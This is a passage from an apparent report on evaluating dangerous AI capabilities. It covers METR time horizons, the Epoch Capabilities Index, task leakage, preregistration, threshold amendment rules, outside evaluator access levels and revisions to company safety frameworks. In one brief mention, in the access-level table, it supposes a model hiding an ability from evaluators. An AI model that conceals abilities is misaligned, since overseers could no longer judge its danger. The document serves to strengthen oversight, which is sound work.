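An anchor task can also give odd results without having leaked. A new scaffold may include a tool that makes one task easy, or the new models may have improved at one kind of work. METR found this ambiguity when it compared the public and private tasks in its test suite. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that leaving out the public 15 per cent of tasks changed the time horizon estimate by no more than 5 to 10 per cent for most models, but cut it from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6.

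Almost all of that drop came from a few public tasks in which the model had to optimise machine-learning code. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised the optimisation tasks. The model also did well on other optimisation tasks, so METR thinks the scores are probably genuine. But a few tasks changed the result by 40 per cent, so an evaluator in this position should publish both figures.

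### METR's time horizon

METR puts tasks on one scale by a different route. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to complete it, and a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The formula closely resembles the Rasch model:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *t* is the human time for the task and *h* is the model's time horizon. The slope β, which METR estimates separately for each model, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of length *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). With a time horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, that length is about 1.2 hours.

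Because METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, it can place a new task on the scale before any AI model has tried it. The scale is therefore only as accurate as the human times. METR pays skilled contractors to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Where nobody has succeeded, it generally relies on an estimate. According to METR's analysis, 80 per cent of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80 per cent of estimates fall within a factor of four.

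If every human time were wrong by the same factor, every time horizon would be wrong by that factor too, but the horizons would still double at the same rate. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people, however, would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. This is reassuring for forecasters, but less so for a developer whose threshold is a fixed number of hours, because crossing it depends on the horizon itself rather than the trend.

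How long a task takes humans is also an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming a straight-line relationship between the two. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

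### Saturation in numbers

A test measures ability most precisely when its tasks are about as difficult as the model is able. In the Rasch model, each task adds P × (1 − P) to the information about ability, and the standard error is one divided by the square root of the total. For 100 equally difficult tasks with one attempt at each:

| Model's success rate | Standard error of its ability |
|---|---|
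| 50% | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.46 |
| 99% | 1.01 |

At a 99 per cent success rate, the evaluator would need about 2,500 tasks to get the precision that 100 tasks give at 50 per cent, so writing harder tasks takes much less work.

The designer also has to choose how widely to vary the difficulty of the tasks. As *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, 1,000 questions of similar difficulty separate models well within a narrow range of ability, while the same number spread over a wide range of difficulty cover more models but give noisier results. A dangerous-capability test has to show whether a model is above or below a threshold, so most of its tasks should be close to that threshold in difficulty, with some harder ones for the next generation of models.

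METR's test suite shows how quickly estimates can become imprecise again after an update. In January 2026, METR released a new version with more long tasks, and the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated time horizon to 2.3 times. Three weeks later, METR added Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this model's estimated time horizon was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that would take a person more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least once, so few tasks were left that could show the limit of its ability.

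With so few hard tasks, results on easy ones can affect the estimate in unexpected ways. When METR altered the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. Occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, so it fell to a 50 per cent success rate at a longer task length, where there were hardly any tasks to correct it.

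Repeating the same tasks does little to help. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at about a third, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Further attempts at those tasks would have added almost no information. The number of different tasks matters more, but it can be very small. *How to game the METR plot* objects that much of the apparent progress in 2025 rested on 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours.

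In May 2026, METR added results for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its suite could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. An evaluator could set such a limit before testing and report any result beyond it as "above 16 hours" instead of a specific number.

### How METR joined its old and new suites

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's first suite, which had 170 tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the January revision, in which METR removed 15 tasks and added 73, for a total of 228. METR also changed the description or the human completion time of 53 other tasks. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31.

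METR then estimated the horizons of 14 models on the new suite. Some of the results, in minutes, were:

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Although none of these models had changed, the estimates for older models fell and those for newer ones rose, so progress looked faster. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for selecting them.

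METR had changed its testing software at the same time, so it ran a separate comparison to isolate the software's effect. It tested five models on the old tasks in both systems, and two of them, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better in the old one. On the new tasks, three models had almost the same horizons in both systems. METR concluded that the software explained only a small share of the change.

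METR did not rerun the oldest models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because doing so would have required large changes to the scaffold. Instead, it combined their old estimates with the new ones for later models. The combined series had a doubling time of 196 days, the same as the original. The three earliest points were identical in both series and strongly influence the slope of a line that starts in 2019, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, and the comparison since 2023 is more informative.

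The revision left 102 tasks unchanged. An evaluator could use tasks like these as anchors by estimating every model's horizon from them alone. If older models' horizons still fell in these estimates, the new tasks could not be the cause.

### The November 2026 update

METR revised the suite again in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Comparing doubling times between suites requires care because they depend on the starting year. On the January suite, the doubling time was 4.3 months for models released since 2023 but 2.9 months for those released since 2024. An evaluator needs results for the same models on both suites to separate a change in the pace of progress from a change in the tasks.

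The new tasks include more open-ended work and some tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

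Linking versions through anchors can correct for a new version that is harder, but not for one that tests something else. If models are strong at coding and weak at judgement, adding judgement tasks lowers their results even if the coding tasks are no harder. An evaluator who adds a new kind of task should keep its results in a separate series at first, then merge the two series only if models rank in much the same order on both.

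### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Evaluators can also link whole benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. No model had been tested on every benchmark, and the scores covered only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. But the models tested on several benchmarks linked those benchmarks, much as anchor tasks link two versions of a test.

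The method became the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single number. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the current formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α, which the Rasch model leaves out, sets how sharply the benchmark separates models whose capability is near its difficulty. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 should score 59 per cent on WeirdML and 72 per cent on ARC-AGI, so the two scores indicate the same capability.

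With the slope added, the scale has no natural unit as well as no natural zero, because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope gives the same predictions. Epoch AI sets both by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 per cent, because scores near the extremes reveal little about ability.

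The index can extend a trend through several generations of saturated benchmarks, and it predicts some other measures well. Ho and colleagues found that estimated capability explained 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. The index is therefore a cheap and useful indicator of when to run a full test, but it is much less suitable for deciding that a model is safe.

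### Where a common scale misleads

Using a single number means assuming that a model that is better at one thing is better at everything. Ho and colleagues found exceptions. Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming, and several scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single capability with four, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI. More dimensions fit the data better but need more shared results to estimate.

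Shared results are often scarce. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, with data on about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Its figures aren't comparable with Epoch AI's because too few results connect the internal and public data, according to an online note titled *Epoch AI*. This makes it harder for outsiders to judge the disputed pace of progress at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers that pace, but most of the key evidence was redacted from the published version.

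Links between benchmarks are weakest for the newest ones. Few models do well on these, so nearly all the scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think this makes the benchmarks look harder than they are. A developer who relied on these difficulty estimates could think a model was further from a dangerous level of capability than it was.

Elicitation can also change between versions. Much of the index's outside data comes from tests that used different scaffolds for different models, and the formula counts any gain from a better scaffold as a gain in the model. Anchor tasks have the same weakness, so the evaluator should link versions using only results from the reference condition.

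Finally, general ability may be a poor guide to a specific one. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on the index. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths inferred from the index with those that OpenAI and Google had reported from internal use. At an 80 per cent success rate, the inferred lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Internal work is messier than benchmark tasks, so the index may still measure benchmark performance correctly, but the gap shows how far a result can drift after two conversions.

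In these cases the general score overestimated a specific ability, but it can also underestimate one. For example, a model with a modest overall score might have had extra training in finding software flaws. An evaluator therefore needs a separate scale for each danger, with its own tasks and anchors.

### Retiring tasks

A task can leave the test for three reasons, and each affects the old results differently.

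| Reason | Sign | What happens to existing results |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Three successive leading models solve it in at least 95% of attempts | They stay in the record |
| Leak | The answer appears in public or in training data, or the task becomes much easier than the other anchors for no legitimate reason | Results stay only for models trained before the leak |
| Fault | The description is confusing or the scoring accepts a shortcut | The evaluator removes them for every model and recalculates |

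The evaluator should apply these rules before seeing how the newest model performed. Otherwise, a developer could find faults mainly in the tasks its model had solved. A task whose description has changed counts as a new task, even if the change looks trivial, so it cannot serve as an anchor.

Replacing tasks gradually is better than replacing them all at once, because a completely new test has no anchors. Anchors need to be neither trivial for the new models nor impossible for the old ones. With gradual replacement, however, the errors in successive links accumulate. If each link has a standard error of 0.2, a comparison across four independent links has a standard error of 0.4. Using more anchors reduces the error in each link. If the differences typically vary by 0.4 from anchor to anchor, the standard error of the shift is about 0.18 with five anchors and about 0.09 with 20.

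### Keeping a secret reserve

Kapoor and colleagues warn that close paraphrases of test tasks can get into training data even when the originals do not. A reserve of unused tasks helps to detect this. Suppose the evaluator writes 120 tasks together, chooses 60 at random for regular use and keeps the other 60 secret. The two halves should be about equally hard, so a model that does much better on the tasks in regular use was probably trained on something like them.

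The reserve has to be large enough for this comparison. If a model solves 70 per cent of the 60 regular tasks but only 50 per cent of 20 reserve tasks, the gap could still be due to chance. The same gap on all 60 reserve tasks would be fairly strong evidence of a leak. But every task the evaluator uses becomes a little less secret, since the model's provider may store it. METR requires the companies that run open models on its behalf to keep no data from its private tasks. The evaluator can use the reserve in batches for the most important decisions and move each used batch into the regular test.

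### Rerunning old models and publishing both series

Evaluators can check the anchors by retesting an old model. Suppose a model from before the leak had an ability of 0.5 on the old scale and gets −0.3 on the new version. The correct shift of 0.8 brings it back to 0.5, but the false shift of 1.4 would put it at 1.1, although the model has not changed. If all five anchors had leaked, the shift would be 2.3 and the model would appear to have reached 2.0. Retesting the old model would reveal that leak even though comparing the anchors with one another could not.

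The evaluator should rerun at least three old models, including one below the threshold and one close to it. A full run of METR's suite needs about 1,000 attempts and typically takes one or two weeks, so this is practical compared with a human trial. Like a crossed run, the reruns have to happen while the old models are still available. METR ran two models on its new tasks in the old software before the models' developer withdrew them.

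During the changeover, the evaluator runs both versions of the test on each new model and publishes both results. METR published its old and new estimates side by side and released the data, so outsiders can see that a faster trend came partly from new tasks. A chart should mark where the version changes and show the two series overlapping, without a smooth line connecting them. The evaluator should also publish the anchors' difficulties on both scales, the reason for dropping any anchor, and the shift between the scales with its standard error. Readers can use the difficulties without seeing the tasks, so the anchors can stay secret.

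The old series can end once two successive new models get the same ability estimate from both versions, within the margin of error. If models reach the top of the old version's scale before then, its last results can only set a lower bound on their ability, and evaluators have to use reruns of older models to link the two versions.

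## Fixing thresholds in advance and controlling later changes

Linking can show which score on a new test corresponds to an old threshold, but it cannot stop a developer from changing the threshold after seeing the results. Some changes are justified, since the old threshold may have relied on a wrong guess about attackers. Evaluators therefore need a way to distinguish justified changes from those made to avoid an unwelcome result, and a revision procedure that outsiders can check.

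### Four questions about a change

Four questions separate most justified revisions from goalpost moving:

1. Did the developer make the change before anyone involved knew the result? Results from snapshots and pilot runs count.
2. Does the reason concern the threat or the measurement? New evidence about attackers does, and so does a fault in the test. A launch date does not.
3. What verdict would the old rule have given?
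4. Do the developer's obligations become weaker?

The table applies them to three invented changes. The first is the earlier case of the company whose hacking tasks had leaked.

| | Replacing leaked tasks after a score of 68 | Raising the threshold from 60 to 65 before training starts | Lowering the threshold from 60 to 50 after a score of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the result? | No | Yes | No |
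| Reason | Measurement: the tasks had leaked | Threat: a study found that attackers need more skill | Threat: a real attack needed less skill than expected |
| Verdict under the old rule | Above the threshold | None yet | Below the threshold |
| Weaker obligations? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conclusion | Replace the tasks, but keep the controls on this model | Justified if the study is sound | Justified, and applies at once |

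In the first case, the company had a good reason to replace its tasks, because the leak may have inflated the score of 68. But a faulty test does not show that a model is safe. The company should have kept the access controls until it had linked the two versions of the test. In the earlier example, linking them put the released model above the threshold. If a change made after the result weakens a company's obligations, it should never determine how the company treats the model that prompted it, however good the reason for the change.

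The second question is hardest to answer when a developer cites a competitor as its reason. The developer may argue that its model would add little danger because a rival already sells an equally capable one. That is a claim about the threat, and it may be true. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that if one company lowers its standards, the baseline falls for every company that measures itself against competitors. A developer that wants to use this argument should state beforehand which rival models count and how it will compare them.

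### Why the choice of analysis matters

A developer can also get the verdict it wants without touching the threshold, by choosing among analyses. Suppose a model is above the threshold, and an evaluator could analyse the results in five reasonable ways, for example by treating cheating runs differently or leaving out doubtful tasks. Each analysis has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly showing the model below the threshold. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is:

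1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67, or 67 per cent

An evaluator who runs all five and reports the most reassuring one will therefore clear this model two times out of three.

Analyses of the same runs are usually correlated, which lowers the figure. If the model happened to fail several tasks that it can normally solve, all five analyses would tend to come out low. If the five analyses always agreed, the chance would be only 20 per cent, because the other four would add no further chance of error. With normally distributed errors and a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, it would be about 49 per cent.

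The simplest remedy is to choose one analysis beforehand, which keeps the chance of passing a dangerous model at 20 per cent. Requiring all five analyses to show the model below the threshold would reduce that chance to 0.03 per cent if their errors are independent. But if each analysis would clear a safe model 90 per cent of the time, the model would pass all five only 59 per cent of the time. Gringras suggests a *specification curve*, which shows the results of every plausible analysis together so that readers can see whether the conclusion depends on one of them.

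Repeating a whole test creates the same problem as choosing among analyses. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) describes a protocol for AI research agents in which every confirmatory audit, once started, uses up part of an error allowance fixed in advance, even if the audit never finishes. A developer with a total allowance of 5 per cent could run one test at 5 per cent or two at 2.5 per cent each, but could not keep testing until the model passed.

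### Preregistration

*Preregistration* means filing a dated study plan before collecting data, in a form where any later change is recorded. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that evaluators register the types of harm, the lowest rate of harmful behaviour the test should detect, the sampling method and the decision criteria before anyone decides on release. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a check on whether evaluators published their test plan before building the test. Gringras considers preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation.

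If publishing a plan would help an attacker or spoil the test, the evaluator can publish a *hash* of it instead, which is a short code calculated from the file. Any change to the file changes the code, so a reader who later gets the file can check that it is the original. In *Located but Not Releasable* (2026), the researchers hashed their thresholds before taking any measurements, along with the conclusion they would draw from each outcome. All three of their first-stage tests failed, and they did not lower the thresholds. However, they used MD5, an old hashing method with which a dishonest evaluator could prepare two different files with the same code. Evaluators should use a more secure method, such as SHA-256.

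Preregistration normally works because the data do not exist yet, but anyone with access to an AI model can run the test first and register the plan afterwards. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes registering the full analysis with a list of eligible model families, then running that analysis on the first eligible model released after registration.

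They tried this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models looked for AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. The researchers ran 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models and recorded every false effect. In about 73 per cent of cases (17 of 23 on one task and 32 of 44 on the other), a combination that produced a false effect in one model did not produce one in the next.

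That figure is less impressive than it looks. On the second task, a false effect meant that at least 53 of 100 answers pointed one way when the true split was even. Random guessing would produce this about 31 per cent of the time, so a lucky false effect would fail to recur about 69 per cent of the time. The study therefore supports using fresh data to remove lucky results, but it is weaker evidence that a deliberately tuned prompt will fail on a new model.

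A developer can follow the same order by settling the scoring, exclusions and decision rule using its previous model, filing them with an outside party, and only then testing the new model or any snapshot of it. In the best-effort condition, the prompts and scaffold have to suit the new model, so the developer leaves them open and instead registers the practice tasks, the budget and the stopping rule.

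### When the plan turns out to be wrong

Researchers rarely follow a plan perfectly. According to *Best Laid Plans*, a guide for psychologists, most departures from preregistered plans in that field are reported unsystematically or not at all. *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* argues that some departures are improvements, because they make a test more demanding or its conclusions more valid. For instance, an evaluator who finds a fault in the scoring program should fix it.

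Rubin (2025) objects that a plan that allows such departures makes a test's reliability no clearer than having no plan. If researchers improve the analysis in response to the data, the chance of a false result rises by an unknown amount. This is a strong objection to reporting only the improved analysis. The evaluator can answer much of it by also reporting the original analysis, whose error rate does not depend on what the data suggested. If the original analysis is plainly broken, the claim should stay unresolved until a new test is run.

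*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) shows how to report later changes. On 6 March 2026, the researchers registered forecasts of how GPT-5.4 Thinking would behave in use. They filed improved forecasts on 20 April, after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes. After looking, they found and corrected an error in some of their estimates. They published the initial, revised and corrected results together and stated that they had made the correction after seeing the outcomes. metaresearch.nl's *Multi-Stage Registration* recommends registering a study in stages, so that readers can check for themselves when and why a plan changed.

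### What adaptive clinical trials allow

Drug researchers may change a trial while it is running if they plan the changes beforehand. The FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline from an international council of regulators and drug companies, covers these *adaptive* trials. Researchers can plan to stop early, recruit more people, concentrate on one group of patients or drop one of two doses. Before the trial starts, they specify when they will look at the data, what they might change, what rule they expect to follow in deciding and what statistical method they will use.

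The method has to allow for extra looks at the data, since each one is another chance of a false positive. A researcher who tests at the 5 per cent level halfway through and again at the end has about an 8 per cent chance of a false positive. Testing at about 3 per cent each time brings that chance back to 5 per cent. The guideline warns that changing the number of participants in response to the effect observed so far can more than double the error rate if the analysis ignores the change.

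In a drug trial, a false positive means that a useless drug appears to work. The matching error in a dangerous-capability test is to declare a dangerous model below the threshold, so evaluators need strict rules for reaching that verdict early. They can be more flexible about giving up on that verdict, because abandoning a claim of safety cannot cause false reassurance. Similarly, the guideline says researchers need fixed criteria for stopping a trial early because the drug works, but it recommends rules they can depart from for stopping because the drug seems not to work.

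Evaluators can also adjust the size of a trial partway through, as drug researchers do. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was too small because far fewer people succeeded without AI than the planners had expected. A planned check of the two groups' combined success rate could have revealed the problem without showing whether AI helped. The researchers could then have recruited more people, if the volunteers took part in waves.

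If a change depends on the difference between groups, the guideline says that an independent committee, not the company running the trial, should see the interim results. Even news of the change can reveal the result. Someone who knows the rule and hears that a trial has grown from 200 people to 274 can work out the effect so far. Allowing only a few sizes, such as 200 and 300, reveals much less.

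The guideline does not cover unplanned changes or changes based entirely on information from outside the trial. Leaked tasks and new public scaffolds, both common reasons to revise an AI test, usually fall into one of those groups. Adaptive rules therefore suit planned changes during a single uplift study or other long test, but evaluators need a separate procedure for changing the protocol between tests.

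### An amendment procedure

The procedure has five rules:

1. **Date every threshold and give it a default.** Each version has a number, a date and a hash, and states what follows from an unclear result.
2. **Apply changes only to later models.** A later model is one for which nobody has yet seen test results, including results from snapshots. Stricter rules can apply at once.
3. **Give verdicts under both rules for one cycle.** If they differ, the stricter one governs.
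4. **Publish a comparison of the old and new texts,** with a reason for each change.
5. **Get approval from someone who does not own the launch,** meaning someone whose targets and pay do not depend on it.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulation could make a halt to development the default when a developer fails to justify the assumptions behind its evaluations, with outside experts reviewing the justification. Barnett and Thiergart believe that many of these assumptions cannot be justified at present, so their rule could stop much of the work on the most advanced models. The claim record for the small-company network has a milder default, which requires the same protections for an unresolved claim as for a defeated one. That is enough only if the protections would work against a dangerous model, and if none would, the default has to be a halt.

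Suppose the developer of the network agent wants to raise its limit on uplift from 15 to 20 percentage points because new evidence shows that small companies recover from break-ins faster than it had assumed. The developer has already tested its current model. In all three tests below, the lower bound on uplift is under 15 points.

| Model | Upper bound on uplift | Under the 15-point limit | Under the 20-point limit | Verdict that governs |
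|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 17 points | Unresolved | Does not apply | Unresolved |
| Next model | 18 points | Unresolved | Supported | Unresolved |
| The one after | 18 points | No longer applies | Supported | Supported |

The delay may leave two models with safeguards they do not need. This drawback is acceptable because the delay applies only to changes that weaken protection. A developer might try to shorten the delay by rushing a minor model through the tests to complete a cycle. To prevent this, each cycle should last at least six months and include a full test of a more capable model.

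### Showing readers what changed

Comparing the texts matters because companies' own accounts omit much of what they change. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of AI companies' safety frameworks and found 392 material changes in the eight revisions that came with an account from the company. The accounts gave no sign of 30 per cent of these changes. For another 34 per cent, they mentioned the commitment or the general type of change but not what had changed or in which direction. Of the changes that weakened a commitment, 70 per cent were either missing from the accounts or described only in these general terms, against 52 per cent of those that strengthened one.

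The figures depend on how Zhu counted the changes. Grouping them by section of the document lowers the combined share from 64 to 49 per cent. AI models did all the independent checks of the coding, and they often disagreed with Zhu about whether an account had announced a change fully or only in part. The gap between weakening and strengthening is harder to dismiss because it appeared in seven of the eight revisions, but it does not show that companies meant to hide anything.

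A *redline*, a marked-up copy that shows every insertion and deletion, prevents silent changes, but readers must still work out which ones matter. Zhu proposes that developers list each material change to a commitment and say whether the change strengthens or weakens it. California requires a justification for a material change, and the EU Code requires a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed, but neither requires such a list. A developer could write "we made our testing requirements more flexible" without naming the test it had dropped.

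An entry for the network agent could read: "We raised the limit on uplift from 15 to 20 points, which makes it weaker, because of new evidence on recovery times. The head of audit approved the change. It applies to models first tested after 1 March." Readers also need the old text to check the entry. Zhu found nine cases of a company replacing a file at the same web address or under the same version label, and two of those replacements contained material changes.

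### Who should do which job

An evaluator inside the developer's team learns faster because they can read a failed run the same day, ask the engineer who built the scaffold what went wrong, and try again without negotiating access. Embedded evaluators in developmental evaluation have the same advantage. But the evaluator's employer gains from a release, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* describes this as a conflict of interest that no improvement in method can resolve. An outside evaluator is easier to trust but starts with less knowledge of the model and usually has less time.

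The inside team is therefore best placed to develop tasks, bring out the model's abilities and look for faults in the test. Outsiders should hold the dated plan, see any interim results, repeat a sample of the tests and decide whether the model has reached the threshold. Someone inside the company, such as the head of internal audit, can approve amendments if they have no stake in the launch. Many companies have not documented such a role for AI risk. Stelling and colleagues assessed 12 companies and scored seven of them zero for internal audit, although published frameworks may not reflect everything a company does.

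Developers can help outside evaluators catch up. OpenAI gives them advice on elicitation and asks them to include at least a baseline run in Codex, its coding agent. It has also given the evaluators METR and Apollo access to its models' reasoning since GPT-5. The advice is useful, but evaluators who followed only that advice would share the developer's blind spots.

Outside evaluators can still depend on the developer, as in the early AI audits, and an evaluator who fears being denied access next time has a reason to be lenient. None of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. The contract should therefore set a fee that does not depend on the verdict, let the evaluator publish after a review limited to security, and specify what access the evaluator will have.

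### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) proposes three access levels, each including everything in the one before. The last row of the table matches these levels to the judgements an evaluator might want to make.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | *Black-box*: asking questions and reading answers and reasoning, with versions that refuse less and filters that can be switched off | *Grey-box*: also fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, and seeing the probability of each word the model might produce | *White-box*: also viewing and changing the model's internal activity, and choosing how to train it |
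| Information | Instructions and tools given to the model, topics in its training data, brief statements about the developer's own results | Also detailed methods behind those results | Also full internal reports and transcripts, and a breakdown of the training data |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Judgements it can support | The model has this ability; a minor update has no obvious new danger | Attackers who can fine-tune the model are unlikely to get this ability from it; the safeguards withstand targeted attacks | The model is unlikely to be hiding an ability; the developer reported its own results accurately |

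Some outside tests have not met even AL1. Anthropic gave outside evaluators a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was too little time to build new tests or repeat failed ones. Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 now. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access to a closed model, so the case for AL3 comes mainly from research on models that anyone can download.

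Giving evaluators deeper access carries risks for the developer. Word probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and an evaluator who works for several companies might pass on what they learn. Developers can reduce these risks by keeping the model on their own servers or having evaluators work on site. During a longer test, the developer may keep changing the model and release a version that the evaluator never saw.

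More of one kind of access does not always make up for less of another. Full transcripts are of little use to an evaluator who has only a week to read them, and extra weeks of black-box testing may never reveal an ability visible only in the model's internal activity. The evaluator should therefore record the access a claim requires before the test, and leave the claim unresolved if the developer provides less.

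## How company thresholds have changed since 2023

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, made if-then commitments to adopt stricter sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), if a model passed stated levels of capability. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it did not yet know what such capable models would require.

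Anthropic had published nine versions of the policy by July 2026, so its record has the most evidence for answering the four questions about a change: whether it came before the result, whether the reason for it concerns the threat or the measurement, what the old rule would have required, and whether it weakens obligations. The table lists the revisions up to May 2026.

| Version | Date | Main change | Effect on obligations |
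|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Longer interval between tests, no fixed safety buffer | Weaker |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; AI research threshold split in two | Stronger on state programmes |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Weaker |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Public goals replace hard commitments; regular risk reports | Weaker on safeguards, stronger on disclosure |
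| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer definition of the AI research threshold | Weaker than under one reading of 3.0 |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board, can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Stronger |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Direction not given in the public summary |

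### Anthropic's review of its first year

When Anthropic adopted version 2.0 of its policy, it admitted four departures from the old one. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and the other three departures affected what the tests could show.

The old policy named placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could work on its own. Anthropic instead used tasks that it considered a better test of whether a model could do work that takes an expert two to eight hours. It conceded that the policy could be read as requiring an amendment before such a switch. Its reason for switching may well have been sound, but the review gave no score on the placeholder tasks, so outsiders could not work out what the result would have been under the old rule.

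Some of the tests also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or asking the model to reason step by step. Anthropic did not change the threshold, but a weaker test lowers the score, which has much the same effect as raising the threshold. The company believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, and began tracking such gaps.

The last departure was the untested sixfold safety buffer. Under the old rule, no score on the tests in the affected domain could support a pass.

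Anthropic disclosed all four problems itself, and without that disclosure outsiders would have had little evidence to judge. But it resolved two of them, the late tests and the missing buffer, by relaxing the rule it had failed to meet. Both changes came after the results and weakened its obligations, so they should not have counted in favour of the models already tested.

### Changes in the spring of 2025

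Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard, which is meant to prevent model theft. The standard had already excluded theft by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The revision, which Anthropic called minor, excluded theft by all sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time the same month, so it made the standard easier to meet just as it took effect. The timing does not prove a motive, and few companies could stop a skilled employee from stealing a model. But under the amendment rules in the previous section, the first ASL-3 models should have met the old standard, or Anthropic should have said that they did not.

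OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI had tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and autonomy, and could not release a model rated "high" for persuasion until safeguards had lowered the rating. It had rated its o1 model "medium", which allowed release. The new framework covered only severe harms, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its usage policies and its rules for model behaviour.

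The change passes the first question because no published rating had reached the blocking level. The reason for it concerns the threat, but is a judgement about how much the harm matters rather than new evidence about persuasion. The change weakened obligations for every later model, because a usage policy sets no capability level at which a release must stop.

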